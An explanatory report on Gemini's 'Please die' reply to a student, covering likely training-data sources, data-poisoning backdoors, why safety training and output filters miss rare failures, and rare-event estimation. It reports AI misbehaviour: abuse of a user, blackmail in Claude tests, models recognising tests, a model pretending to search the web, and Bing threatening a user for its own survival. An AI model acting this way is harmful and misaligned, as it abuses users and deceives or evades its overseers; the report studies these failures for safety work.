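### Abuse of people who ask for homework help

The second proposed source fits the situation better than fiction does, since students who paste their homework into a forum sometimes get insults back. In *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die*, a user on Google's developer forum defended the message, which shows that some people are this hostile to suspected cheats. Text of this kind could have supplied the direct address to the user and the phrase "waste of time". Telling a stranger to die is also a common form of online abuse.

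But people who insult others on forums usually say what the target did wrong. A model imitating them would probably have called Reddy lazy or told him to do his own homework, perhaps with some swearing. Gemini did neither, and its message is formal and free of slang. It would also be odd for a forum user to call someone "human". Forum insults could help explain why a homework question led to hostility, but they don't explain most of the wording well.

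Gemini could also have learned insults from the offensive text that Google sometimes puts in its rating data, although Google includes that text to make Gemini less likely to use them.

### Writing by self-hating people

With "you" changed to "I", much of the message would read like something a depressed person might write. Feeling unneeded and a burden to others is a common theme in such writing, and the repeated "please" sounds more like despair than contempt. People who are angry with themselves also sometimes write "you are worthless" and mean themselves, so the message's use of "you" is not strong evidence against this explanation. But they would be very unlikely to call themselves "human" or to begin with "This is for you".

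Later Gemini models have written about themselves in a similar style. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) quotes a reply in which Gemini called itself a disgrace "to this planet", then to the universe, and finally to "all possible and impossible universes". Like the message to Reddy, the reply repeats one sentence pattern and makes the insult larger each time.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs of this tendency in chatbots treated as therapy clients. In one version of the test, Gemini 3.0 Pro got the maximum score of 72 on a questionnaire about trauma-related shame, while ChatGPT never scored above 3. The paper notes that such answers are usually attributed to imitation, since people have written a great deal about their own anxiety and trauma, and it does not claim that Gemini suffers.

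This shows that Gemini models can readily write self-hating text, but the evidence comes from later models, and Khadangi and colleagues set up a conversation that invited it. The shared sentence pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that starts repeating a pattern tends to continue it regardless of what text it learned from, and any writer can make an insult grander by moving from society to the universe.

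A mixture of sources explains the message better than any single one. The word "human" probably came from fiction, while the ideas of being unneeded and a burden could have come from people writing about hating themselves or from ordinary online abuse. "Burden on society" also appears in discussions of ageing populations, the subject of Reddy's coursework.

### Planted text

Some people online suspected that someone had planted the message in Gemini's training data. Such an attack, called data poisoning, is possible in principle. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need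 to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

In the main experiments, the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the models behaved normally without it. Anthropic calls such behaviours "low-stakes". The researchers did not test whether these behaviours would persist after realistic safety training, which Gemini had gone through.

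Nothing known about Reddy's case suggests that anyone planted the message. His last prompt contained ordinary quiz text and some leftovers from a web page, with no phrase that looks like a trigger. The blank space that one user blamed for the hostile replies would make a bad trigger, because so many prompts end with a space that the abuse would have appeared constantly.

A planted behaviour should also be repeatable. Other students presumably had the same quiz, and anyone could copy Reddy's prompts from the shared page, yet nobody is known to have received the same message in an unrelated chat. Nobody has claimed responsibility either, although a prankster might have wanted credit once the story was in the news.

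An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could still have chosen a very rare trigger, perhaps one made of invisible characters, but Reddy would then have had to set it off by accident while copying a gerontology quiz.

If 250 documents can change how a large model behaves, as in the study, the text behind the hostile reply need not have been common in Gemini's training data. The comparison is limited, because an attacker's documents all pair the same trigger with the same response, while novels and forum arguments are far less consistent.

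## Why did safety training and filters not stop the message?

Google had trained Gemini not to send users messages like this one, and the app was supposed to check every draft before anyone saw it. Both safeguards failed to stop the 60-word message. They work in very different ways, so they may well have failed for different reasons.

### What Google forbids

Google published its rules for the Gemini app on 25 July 2024, less than four months before the message and after a run of embarrassing incidents with its AI summaries. According to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024), Gemini was supposed to avoid encouraging suicide, among other things.

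Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Gemini should not make "malicious attacks", bully or threaten individuals, or encourage dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm. The message clearly broke the rule on bullying. The rule on dangerous activities fits slightly less well, because its only example about suicide is about giving instructions, which the message did not do. But it is hard to read "Please die" as anything but encouragement.

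In the same guidelines, Google admits that because language models are probabilistic, Gemini may sometimes break the rules, "especially in response to challenging prompts". Two true-or-false questions from a gerontology course are not challenging in that sense, so Google had little reason to expect a failure there. Google was still using almost the same wording for this warning in August 2026.

Google's 2025 technical report *Gemini 2.5* sets out rules for the models themselves, which also cover harassment and the promotion of suicide. The rules require refusals to be respectful and to assume nothing about the user's intent. Even if Gemini had detected cheating, as some readers believed, these rules would not have allowed it to scold the student, let alone abuse him.

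### How Google trains and tests its models

The same report describes the training in detail. It covers later models than the one Reddy probably used, but Google carried over some of the methods from Gemini 1.5, including vetted examples of good replies and safety tests before release.

Google first removes some harmful text from the pre-training data, but only text that breaks its strictest policies. It then collects adversarial prompts, which are meant to provoke a bad reply, from people and other models. If the model's reply breaks a policy or refuses a harmless request, Google has the reply revised and trains the model on the better version. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Their scores come partly from predicted human ratings and partly from a "critic", a model that grades replies against written criteria.

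Google also uses Gemini models to attack other Gemini models, a method it calls automated red teaming. The attacking models earn rewards for drawing out replies that break a policy or are unhelpful, and other Gemini models judge the replies. The table gives the violation rates these attacks found.

| Model | Unhelpful replies | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (version 002) | 9.5% | 38.3% |
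| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |

The attackers were deliberately searching for weaknesses, so an ordinary user of 1.5 Flash faced a risk far below 38%. But the figures show how much bad behaviour remained after safety training, and that such attacks could still find plenty of it in the later models.

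Google found that the 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests, so it trained the 2.5 models to refuse less. On one automated test of English text, 2.0 Flash broke the policies 12.7% less than 1.5 Flash did, while 2.5 Flash broke them only 8.2% less than 1.5 Flash. When Google's staff reviewed the 2.5 models' violations, the serious-looking ones were mostly false alarms, and the rest came mainly from explicit requests for sexual or hateful material. Reddy's chat contained no such requests.

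Before a release, a separate team runs further tests with prompts that the developers have not seen. Google's later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model scores better than its predecessor on automated tests of both safety and tone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards that operate while people use the model, and monitoring after launch.

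Tests like these are bad at finding very rare failures in ordinary use. If a model gave a hostile reply to one ordinary prompt in ten million, a test with 100,000 such prompts would have only a 1% chance of finding one. Testers therefore concentrate on adversarial prompts, which reveal far more problems per attempt, but they may never try an ordinary prompt such as a quiz about grandparents.

### Why training does not remove a behaviour

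Reinforcement learning can directly penalise only the replies that the model writes during training. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why this matters. Treat each possible reply y as a single option with its own score z, and let the softmax turn the scores into probabilities p. If r is the reward for a reply and r̄ is the average reward, a small change in the score of reply y changes the average reward at the rate

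$$\frac{\partial \bar{r}}{\partial z_y} = p_y\,(r_y - \bar{r})$$

Training pushes each reply's score up or down in proportion to the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose that good replies get a reward of 1, hostile ones get −1, and nearly all replies are good. A hostile reply with a probability of 1% then gets a push of about −0.02, while one with a probability of one in a billion gets a push ten million times weaker.

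Training usually does not directly discourage a very rare reply, because the developer's limited sample is unlikely to include it. Even among 100 million training replies, a one-in-a-billion reply has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Training is therefore good at making common faults rare but much worse at reducing faults that are already rare.

Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, since a model that is free to change without limit tends to find strange ways to earn rewards. It is unclear whether Google did this for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With such a penalty, the best the training can achieve is

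$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r_y/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. If a hostile reply earns 10β less than an ordinary one, training makes it about 22,000 times rarer relative to the ordinary one. No finite reward brings its probability down to zero.

Safety training works as well as it does mainly because its effects spread across conversations, which the simplified version leaves out. A real model uses the same parameters to produce every reply, rather than storing a separate score for each, so penalising an insult in one conversation should make insults less likely in others. Without this spread, the method would fail, because no developer could sample every possible insult. A model's protection against rare failures therefore depends mostly on how far the effect of training spreads.

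### How far the effect spreads

Some of the best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude misbehaving in invented scenarios such as the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

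But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Another set of examples showed the assistant giving careful advice to a user who faced the ethical dilemma. This set reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as one 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did best in the audits.

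Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pre-training when its safety training covers a situation too little. They think this happened with Claude 4, because nearly all its safety training was ordinary chats, while the tests had it act through software tools. Their experiments support this explanation but do not prove it.

More recent work at Anthropic has not made the problem look smaller. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. (Alignment training is a broader term that includes safety training.)

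This explanation is hard to apply directly to Gemini because Reddy's conversation was an ordinary chat, the setting that such training usually covers best. Kutasov and colleagues say that chat-based training had been sufficient for models that people mainly used for chat. Thin coverage is more plausible if the last prompt, with its two questions and stray page text, differed enough from Gemini's training examples to weaken the effect of the training. Three similar prompts had caused no trouble, however, so the effect would have to depend on small differences between prompts.

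Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on identifying which features of the context drove the model's decision. Anthropic now does this with tools that examine a model's internal activity. Google could in principle have done something similar with Reddy's conversation.

#### Within a single reply

The effect of safety training can also fade as a reply goes on. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2024, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, a small Google model, with the versions of the same models from before safety training. Each pair received the same harmful questions followed by the same harmful answers. At every position in the answer, the researchers measured how much the two models disagreed about the next token, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

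$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{after}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(v)}{P_{\text{before}}(v)}$$

Here k is the position, v is a possible next token, and the two probabilities come from the models after and before safety training. The divergence is zero if the two models agree completely. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, if the safety-trained model gives 95% to a word that begins a refusal and the earlier model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2. If they give it 60% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.02.

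Qi and colleagues found that models with and without safety training differed greatly over the first few tokens of an answer and much less after that. Safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal. Once an answer had begun another way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have.

Researchers have since found ways to extend the effect of safety training beyond the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues did this by training a model on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B that learned to produce a special token when a reply was going wrong, then discard the text so far and start again. The share of unsafe replies fell from 6.1% to 1.5%.

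Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had this weakness, it would help explain why the abuse continued to the end. The first few tokens of its reply were harmless, so safety training would have had the most influence when there was little to correct and less once the insults began. A model that had learned to break off a harmful reply might have stopped after "You are not special".

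This is an extrapolation, though, because the experiments tested small models on harmful requests, which a model should refuse, rather than on quiz questions, which it should answer "True" or "False". Nobody seems to have measured whether a model's training against unprovoked insults fades in the same way.

### How Gemini's documented filters work

An output filter checks the model's reply, so it can stop a hostile message regardless of why the model wrote it. CBS News reported at the time that Google said Gemini had safety filters to prevent disrespectful, violent or dangerous discussions. Google has not published how the Gemini app's filter works, so the closest guide is the documentation for the filters it offers to developers.

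In July 2024 Google offered developers four adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, the software rated the probability that a text was unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. By default, it blocked anything rated medium or high. The rating measured how likely the text was to be harmful, not how bad the harm would be. In Google's example, the software might rate "The robot punched me" as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence.

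This distinction should not have mattered much for the message to Reddy, which was both clearly abusive and severe. The definitions of the categories could have mattered more. In the July 2024 documentation, harassment meant negative comments about someone's identity or "protected attributes", which usually include race and religion. The message attacks Reddy as an individual and as a human being, so it does not obviously qualify. But Google defined hate speech at the time as anything rude, disrespectful or profane, and dangerous content as anything that encouraged harmful acts, so the message should have fallen under at least one of those categories. The current version, Google's *Safety settings*, defines harassment more broadly, as content that is abusive, threatening or intended to bully.

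Business customers get a more elaborate system, which gives each text separate scores from 0 to 1 for the probability and severity of harm, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. By default, the system blocks the text if either score is too high. For models older than Gemini 1.5, it used only the probability score by default.

Since Gemini 2.5, these adjustable filters have been off unless the developer turns them on. Google's stated reason is the models' "inherent safety", which means it now relies more on training and less on filters in its developer products. The consumer app may be different.

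Google Cloud also states that its filters give the model no feedback and that it does not update the adjustable filters for a model after releasing it. If the Gemini app followed the same practice, the action Google said it took against similar outputs was probably not a better filter for the existing model. But Google controls the app and could easily have treated it differently.

### The cost of a stricter filter

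A filter for a mass product has to be extremely accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that Gemini writes a billion replies a day and one in ten million is hostile. A filter that catches 99% of those 100 hostile replies still lets one through each day. If it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless replies, it blocks about a million of them a day, and only about one in 10,000 blocked replies is hostile.

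Google could choose a different threshold, but at a price. The table adds two further invented settings.

| Setting | Hostile replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly blocked | Hostile replies shown per day | Harmless replies blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.01% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Medium | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 million |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 | 10 million |

Every ten days, the strict setting would block nine more hostile replies than the medium one, along with 90 million more harmless replies. Many of those harmless replies would probably have gone to people with good reasons to discuss difficult subjects, such as nurses, novelists and people studying elder abuse.

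Real filters involve the same trade-off. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compared several and found that some caught more unsafe text but also blocked more harmless text. It also notes that every check adds cost and delay, and that checking a reply may mean holding it back before the user sees any of it. The wait would be short for a 60-word message.

A second check can improve the trade-off considerably. If another filter of the same quality checked only the replies flagged at the medium setting, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, the number of harmless replies blocked would fall from a million to about 1,000 a day. About two hostile replies would get through instead of one.

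*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests a similar arrangement. A probe, which is a small, cheap classifier, handles the clear cases, and a full language model, Gemini Flash, checks a text only when the probe's result is uncertain. The combination was more accurate than Gemini Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The paper came more than a year after the message and suggests that accuracy at an affordable price was still a research problem for Google.

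### Was the message too obvious to miss?

The message seems like it should have been easy to catch. It is short and direct, insults the reader in almost every sentence, and has no fictional setting that might excuse it.

Google gives developers a similar example, in which the model has instructions to be "as mean as possible" and to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In Google Cloud's sample result, the filter blocks the reply, with a harassment probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both of which count as medium. A message that tells a real person to die should have scored at least as high.

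If a filter blocked 99 of 100 hostile replies, people would only hear about the one it missed, so a single failure doesn't show that the filter was bad in general. However, filters mostly fail on borderline text, and this message was not borderline.

Two days later, another user continued the chat and got at least two hostile drafts, which also suggests that the failure was systematic rather than bad luck. If the filter missed 1% of such replies at random, it would miss two in a row only once in 10,000 times. The user may have made many attempts and posted only the worst, but a consistent weakness is the more natural explanation. The later drafts also make it less likely that the filter broke down briefly on the day of the original message.

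The subject of the conversation, elder abuse, could have caused such a weakness. A student of the subject may need to see an example of a verbal threat, and Google says in its guidelines that it considers educational uses when it evaluates a reply. If the filter considered the whole conversation, it might have treated the abuse as course material, which would explain why it missed both the original message and the later drafts.

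The filter may also have been trained on too few examples of unprovoked abuse. Most harmful replies that developers collect come from adversarial prompts, so a filter trained on them may have learned to rely on signs of a harmful request, and Reddy's prompts contained none. This explanation fits the original message well. It fits the later drafts less well because the chat by then contained open hostility and the user had talked about not wanting to die.

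Cost is a weaker explanation. The app could have saved money by checking conversations only lightly when they seemed harmless, and this one would have seemed very safe after 19 polite answers about ageing, but even a light check should recognise "Please die". A loose threshold is also a weaker explanation, because it would mainly let through doubtful cases.

Google could have tested most of these explanations in an afternoon by running the message through the filter, first alone and then with the preceding conversation included. If the filter blocked the message alone but allowed it with the conversation, something in the chat, such as the subject of the coursework, had caused the filter to miss it.

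## How rare are such replies, and what can one case prove?

We do not know how often Gemini writes such messages, and we still would not know even if we fully understood why the filter failed. Calculating a rate requires the number of hostile replies and the total number of replies, and Google has published neither.

### Users and replies

In October 2024, the month before the message, Gemini had 9 million daily and 90 million monthly users, according to figures disclosed in an antitrust case against Google and reported in 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*. By March 2025 it had 35 million daily and 350 million monthly users. Such counts presumably cover only the chatbot app, and Google had an interest in looking small in that court, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users*. The app had 950 million monthly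 users by July 2026, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026), and passed a billion by October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

Any count of Gemini's replies is a guess. The free app had run on Gemini 1.5 Flash for about 110 days when Reddy got the message. If 9 million people used the app each day and got five replies each, Gemini wrote about five billion replies in that time. The total would be about two billion at two replies each, or 20 billion at 20.

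One known hostile reply in five billion suggests a rate of one in five billion, but a single event is a poor basis for an estimate. If hostile replies occur independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

One observed case is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number of cases anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6. The rate could therefore be anywhere from one in 200 billion to one in 900 million. A second known case would raise the lower limit tenfold, to about one in 20 billion, but would hardly change the upper limit.

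### Which failures become public

Missing reports add far more uncertainty than chance does. The public hears about a hostile reply only if the user saves and posts it and the post spreads. Reddy's sister was sitting next to him and shared a link, and the message was short and shocking enough for a headline. Another user might have closed the window after a milder insult, and someone in distress might have told nobody.

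Incident databases have the same bias. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,129 came from a monitor that groups news reports, so the count depends heavily on what journalists find interesting. The table shows how the estimate for Gemini changes with the share of hostile replies that become public, if we still assume five billion replies and one known case.

| Share that becomes public | Best estimate of the rate | 95% range |
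|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 900 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20 million to 1 in 90,000 |

The highest rate in the table is about two million times the lowest. The best estimate in the last row is probably too high. It implies about 90 such replies a day, and at that rate a few more of the recipients would surely have posted a link. The middle row implies about one a day, which is hard to rule out.

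A rate estimated from one case also tends to be too high, because people only ask about the rate of a failure after it has made the news. Suppose a chatbot could fail in 20 equally shocking ways, each with a true rate of one in 100 billion replies. In five billion replies, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63%. Anyone who estimated that failure's rate from its single occurrence would get one in five billion, which is 20 times too high.

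### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 prompts and get no hostile reply. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. The highest rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, a service that writes 100 million replies a day would produce 30,000 failures a day.

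The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But testers would need about 300 million clean results to bring the limit down to one failure a day in such a service. The rule also works only if the test prompts resemble real ones, the graders recognise every failure and the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A safe reply to one wording is therefore weak evidence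 that a slightly different wording will also get one. If replies to ordinary prompts are as sensitive to wording, the two questions and stray page text in Reddy's last prompt could have mattered more than they seem to.

Testers also often sample only one reply to each prompt. When Angell and colleagues took the single most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase may come from grading errors, because a model judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, about 63% of the requests would appear to get a harmful answer even if none did.

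Models can often tell when they are being tested, too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the standard test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved help with school assignments, so a model might mistake a session like Reddy's for a test.

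### Estimating failures that testers have not seen

#### Making the rare reply common

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a rare event without waiting for it. The researcher changes the odds so that the event happens often, counts how often it happens, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an outcome x and q(x) is its altered probability, then

$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_A(x)\right]$$

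where A is the rare event and the last term is 1 if x belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Suppose an altered model gives 100 hostile replies in 1,000 attempts, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 0.1 divided by 100,000, or one in a million, after only 1,000 attempts. But if the original model can be hostile in ways that the altered one rarely tries, the estimate will usually be too low.

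*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this idea on very small models the month before Reddy got the message. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs of a given type, such as strings of Spanish words, would make a model choose a particular next token. They found the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

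Importance sampling worked best. The alternative was to fit a distribution to the model's internal activity and estimate the rare event's probability from the tail. This was less accurate, but it still beat ordinary sampling and does not require finding an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton think such methods may be needed for failures that no search can find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises both approaches. For the rarest events, importance sampling often finds no example and its estimate falls to zero, while the alternative tends to give estimates that are too high.

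More recently, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies by shifting a model's internal activity towards harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjusted the parameters of GPT-2 and a small version of Google's Gemma 2, and tested events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, on average 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Each estimate took only 128 samples once the altered model was ready. The events had to be easy to verify, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and hostility is harder to define.

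Both of these methods keep the prompt fixed and vary only the reply. If Google still has the original model, it could use one of them to estimate how likely an abusive reply was after Reddy's 20 prompts. That estimate would not give the rate across all conversations, which depends on how often other users write prompts that carry a similar risk.

#### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with the variation between prompts. Their method has five steps:

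1. Draw a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the kind that the model will receive after release.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
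5. Extend the line to a rarer share of prompts, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

If ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in n reaches, and a and b describe the fitted line, the last two steps are

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the tail is close to a straight line on this scale. Suppose the line gives a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaviour for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Extending it gives about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could see from this that a dangerous prompt was likely to turn up after release, even if every test reply had been harmless.

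Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, sent to several versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

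In a test closer to ordinary use, they also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then forecast how likely the worst set was to make Claude choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

Applying the method to Gemini would mean extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, while five billion replies would be five million times as many as a sample of 1,000. They also assumed that people would use the model in the same way after release. Because only ten prompts determine the line, a forecast can change a lot from one sample to the next. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that such forecasts are more accurate, though this does not necessarily reduce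 the risk.

#### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use real ChatGPT conversations instead of invented prompts. Real conversations include the messy pasted text that testers may never think of. The researchers take a random sample, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model counts the misbehaviour in these replies, which gives a forecast that the researchers compare with what happens after the release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

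Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. However, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test system and the real one, which they think engineers can fix.

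The method is much weaker for failures as rare as the message to Reddy. The researchers set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, which would be 3,000 a day in a service that writes 100 million. They also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million (the chance is about 10%).

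In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a way to reach rarer behaviour without access to a model's internals. They start with computer-generated prompts, keep those that got the worst replies, vary them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, for example, four rounds reach the worst one in 10,000. In some cases they needed only 200 queries. But they tested for replies that were too long or repetitive, and they say their probabilities are not estimates of how often such replies occur in real use.

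### Noise or a counterexample?

People who see the message as noise have a good argument. Even if hostile replies were as common as one in 50 million, someone who got five replies a day would wait an average of about 27,000 years to see one. Ordinary errors, such as wrong medical advice, almost certainly harm more people. A company that wants to reduce the total harm from its chatbot should usually work on those first.

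But the average risk can be low even when the risk to a few users is high. A rate of one in 50 million could mean a 1% risk in one of every 500,000 contexts and almost no risk in the rest. The harm also depends on who reads the message, as Reddy's sister pointed out.

People concerned with the worst case ask what a model might ever do, rather than what it usually does. Wu and Hilton give two main reasons. A model may handle far more inputs after release than it did in training, so training on average behaviour cannot rule out a failure that is unacceptable even once. Rare inputs can also become common, especially if someone looks for them. Similarly, once Reddy's sister posted the link, anyone could continue from a context that may have arisen only once.

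The worst case matters more when models act as well as talk. Gemini's message could do harm only through the person who read it, but an AI agent can run code, delete files or make payments before anyone checks. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a company's database, and argue that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times with a billion users. The risk also grows with the length of the task. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error, a 1,000-step task has about a one-in-1,000 chance.

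Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what an agent may do and requiring approval for irreversible steps. An insult in a homework chat is also not evidence that the same model would delete a database. The argument about agents is a reason to demand stronger proof of reliability, but it doesn't depend on the message Reddy received.

The disagreement depends mostly on how much harm one failure can do. Average performance is a reasonable guide for most chatbot use, where a bad reply is unpleasant but harmless, but a poor one where a single failure could kill someone or destroy something irreplaceable.

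### What one case can refute

One case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. If the transcript is complete, the message disproves the claim that Gemini never abuses a user who has not provoked it. It also shows that 19 polite answers do not guarantee that the next one will be polite. Even if Reddy deleted an instruction, the message disproves the claim that Google's safety checks stop every obvious violation, since Google said the message broke its policies.

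Google did not make any of these claims, and its guidelines had warned that Gemini might sometimes break the rules.

Claims about rates are much harder to refute. If someone claimed that fewer than one reply in a million was hostile, the message would be no evidence against it, because that rate would allow up to 5,000 hostile replies in five billion. The message would be stronger evidence against a claim of fewer than one in 100 billion, because at that rate the chance of even one case in five billion replies is about 5%. The bias towards failures that make the news weakens this evidence too.

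The message cannot show that Gemini was less safe than its competitors. That comparison would require knowing how often each chatbot produces such replies, and users of each would have to be about equally likely to report them. The message also cannot show that safety training does not work. If training had reduced hostile replies from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, it would have prevented nearly all of them, and Reddy could still have received his.

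## Have other chatbots, or later Gemini models, done the same?

Chatbots from at least two other companies have also insulted or threatened users. Gemini has since become better known for insulting itself. The cases differ in whether the user provoked the reply, how long the conversation was, whether the company named a cause, and whether the behaviour came back.

### Bing and Copilot

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Within days they were posting hostile replies from it. *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes one in which Bing accused a user of trying to "deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me". The user had only insisted that the year was 2023 and not 2022. The technology news site GeekWire reported that a conversation with Bing unsettled Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, so much that he could not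 sleep, though he had deliberately asked about the darker side of its character. Bing also made threats, telling Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

Within about a week, Microsoft named two causes in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first days of testing. The company wrote that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes copied the user's tone, but Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

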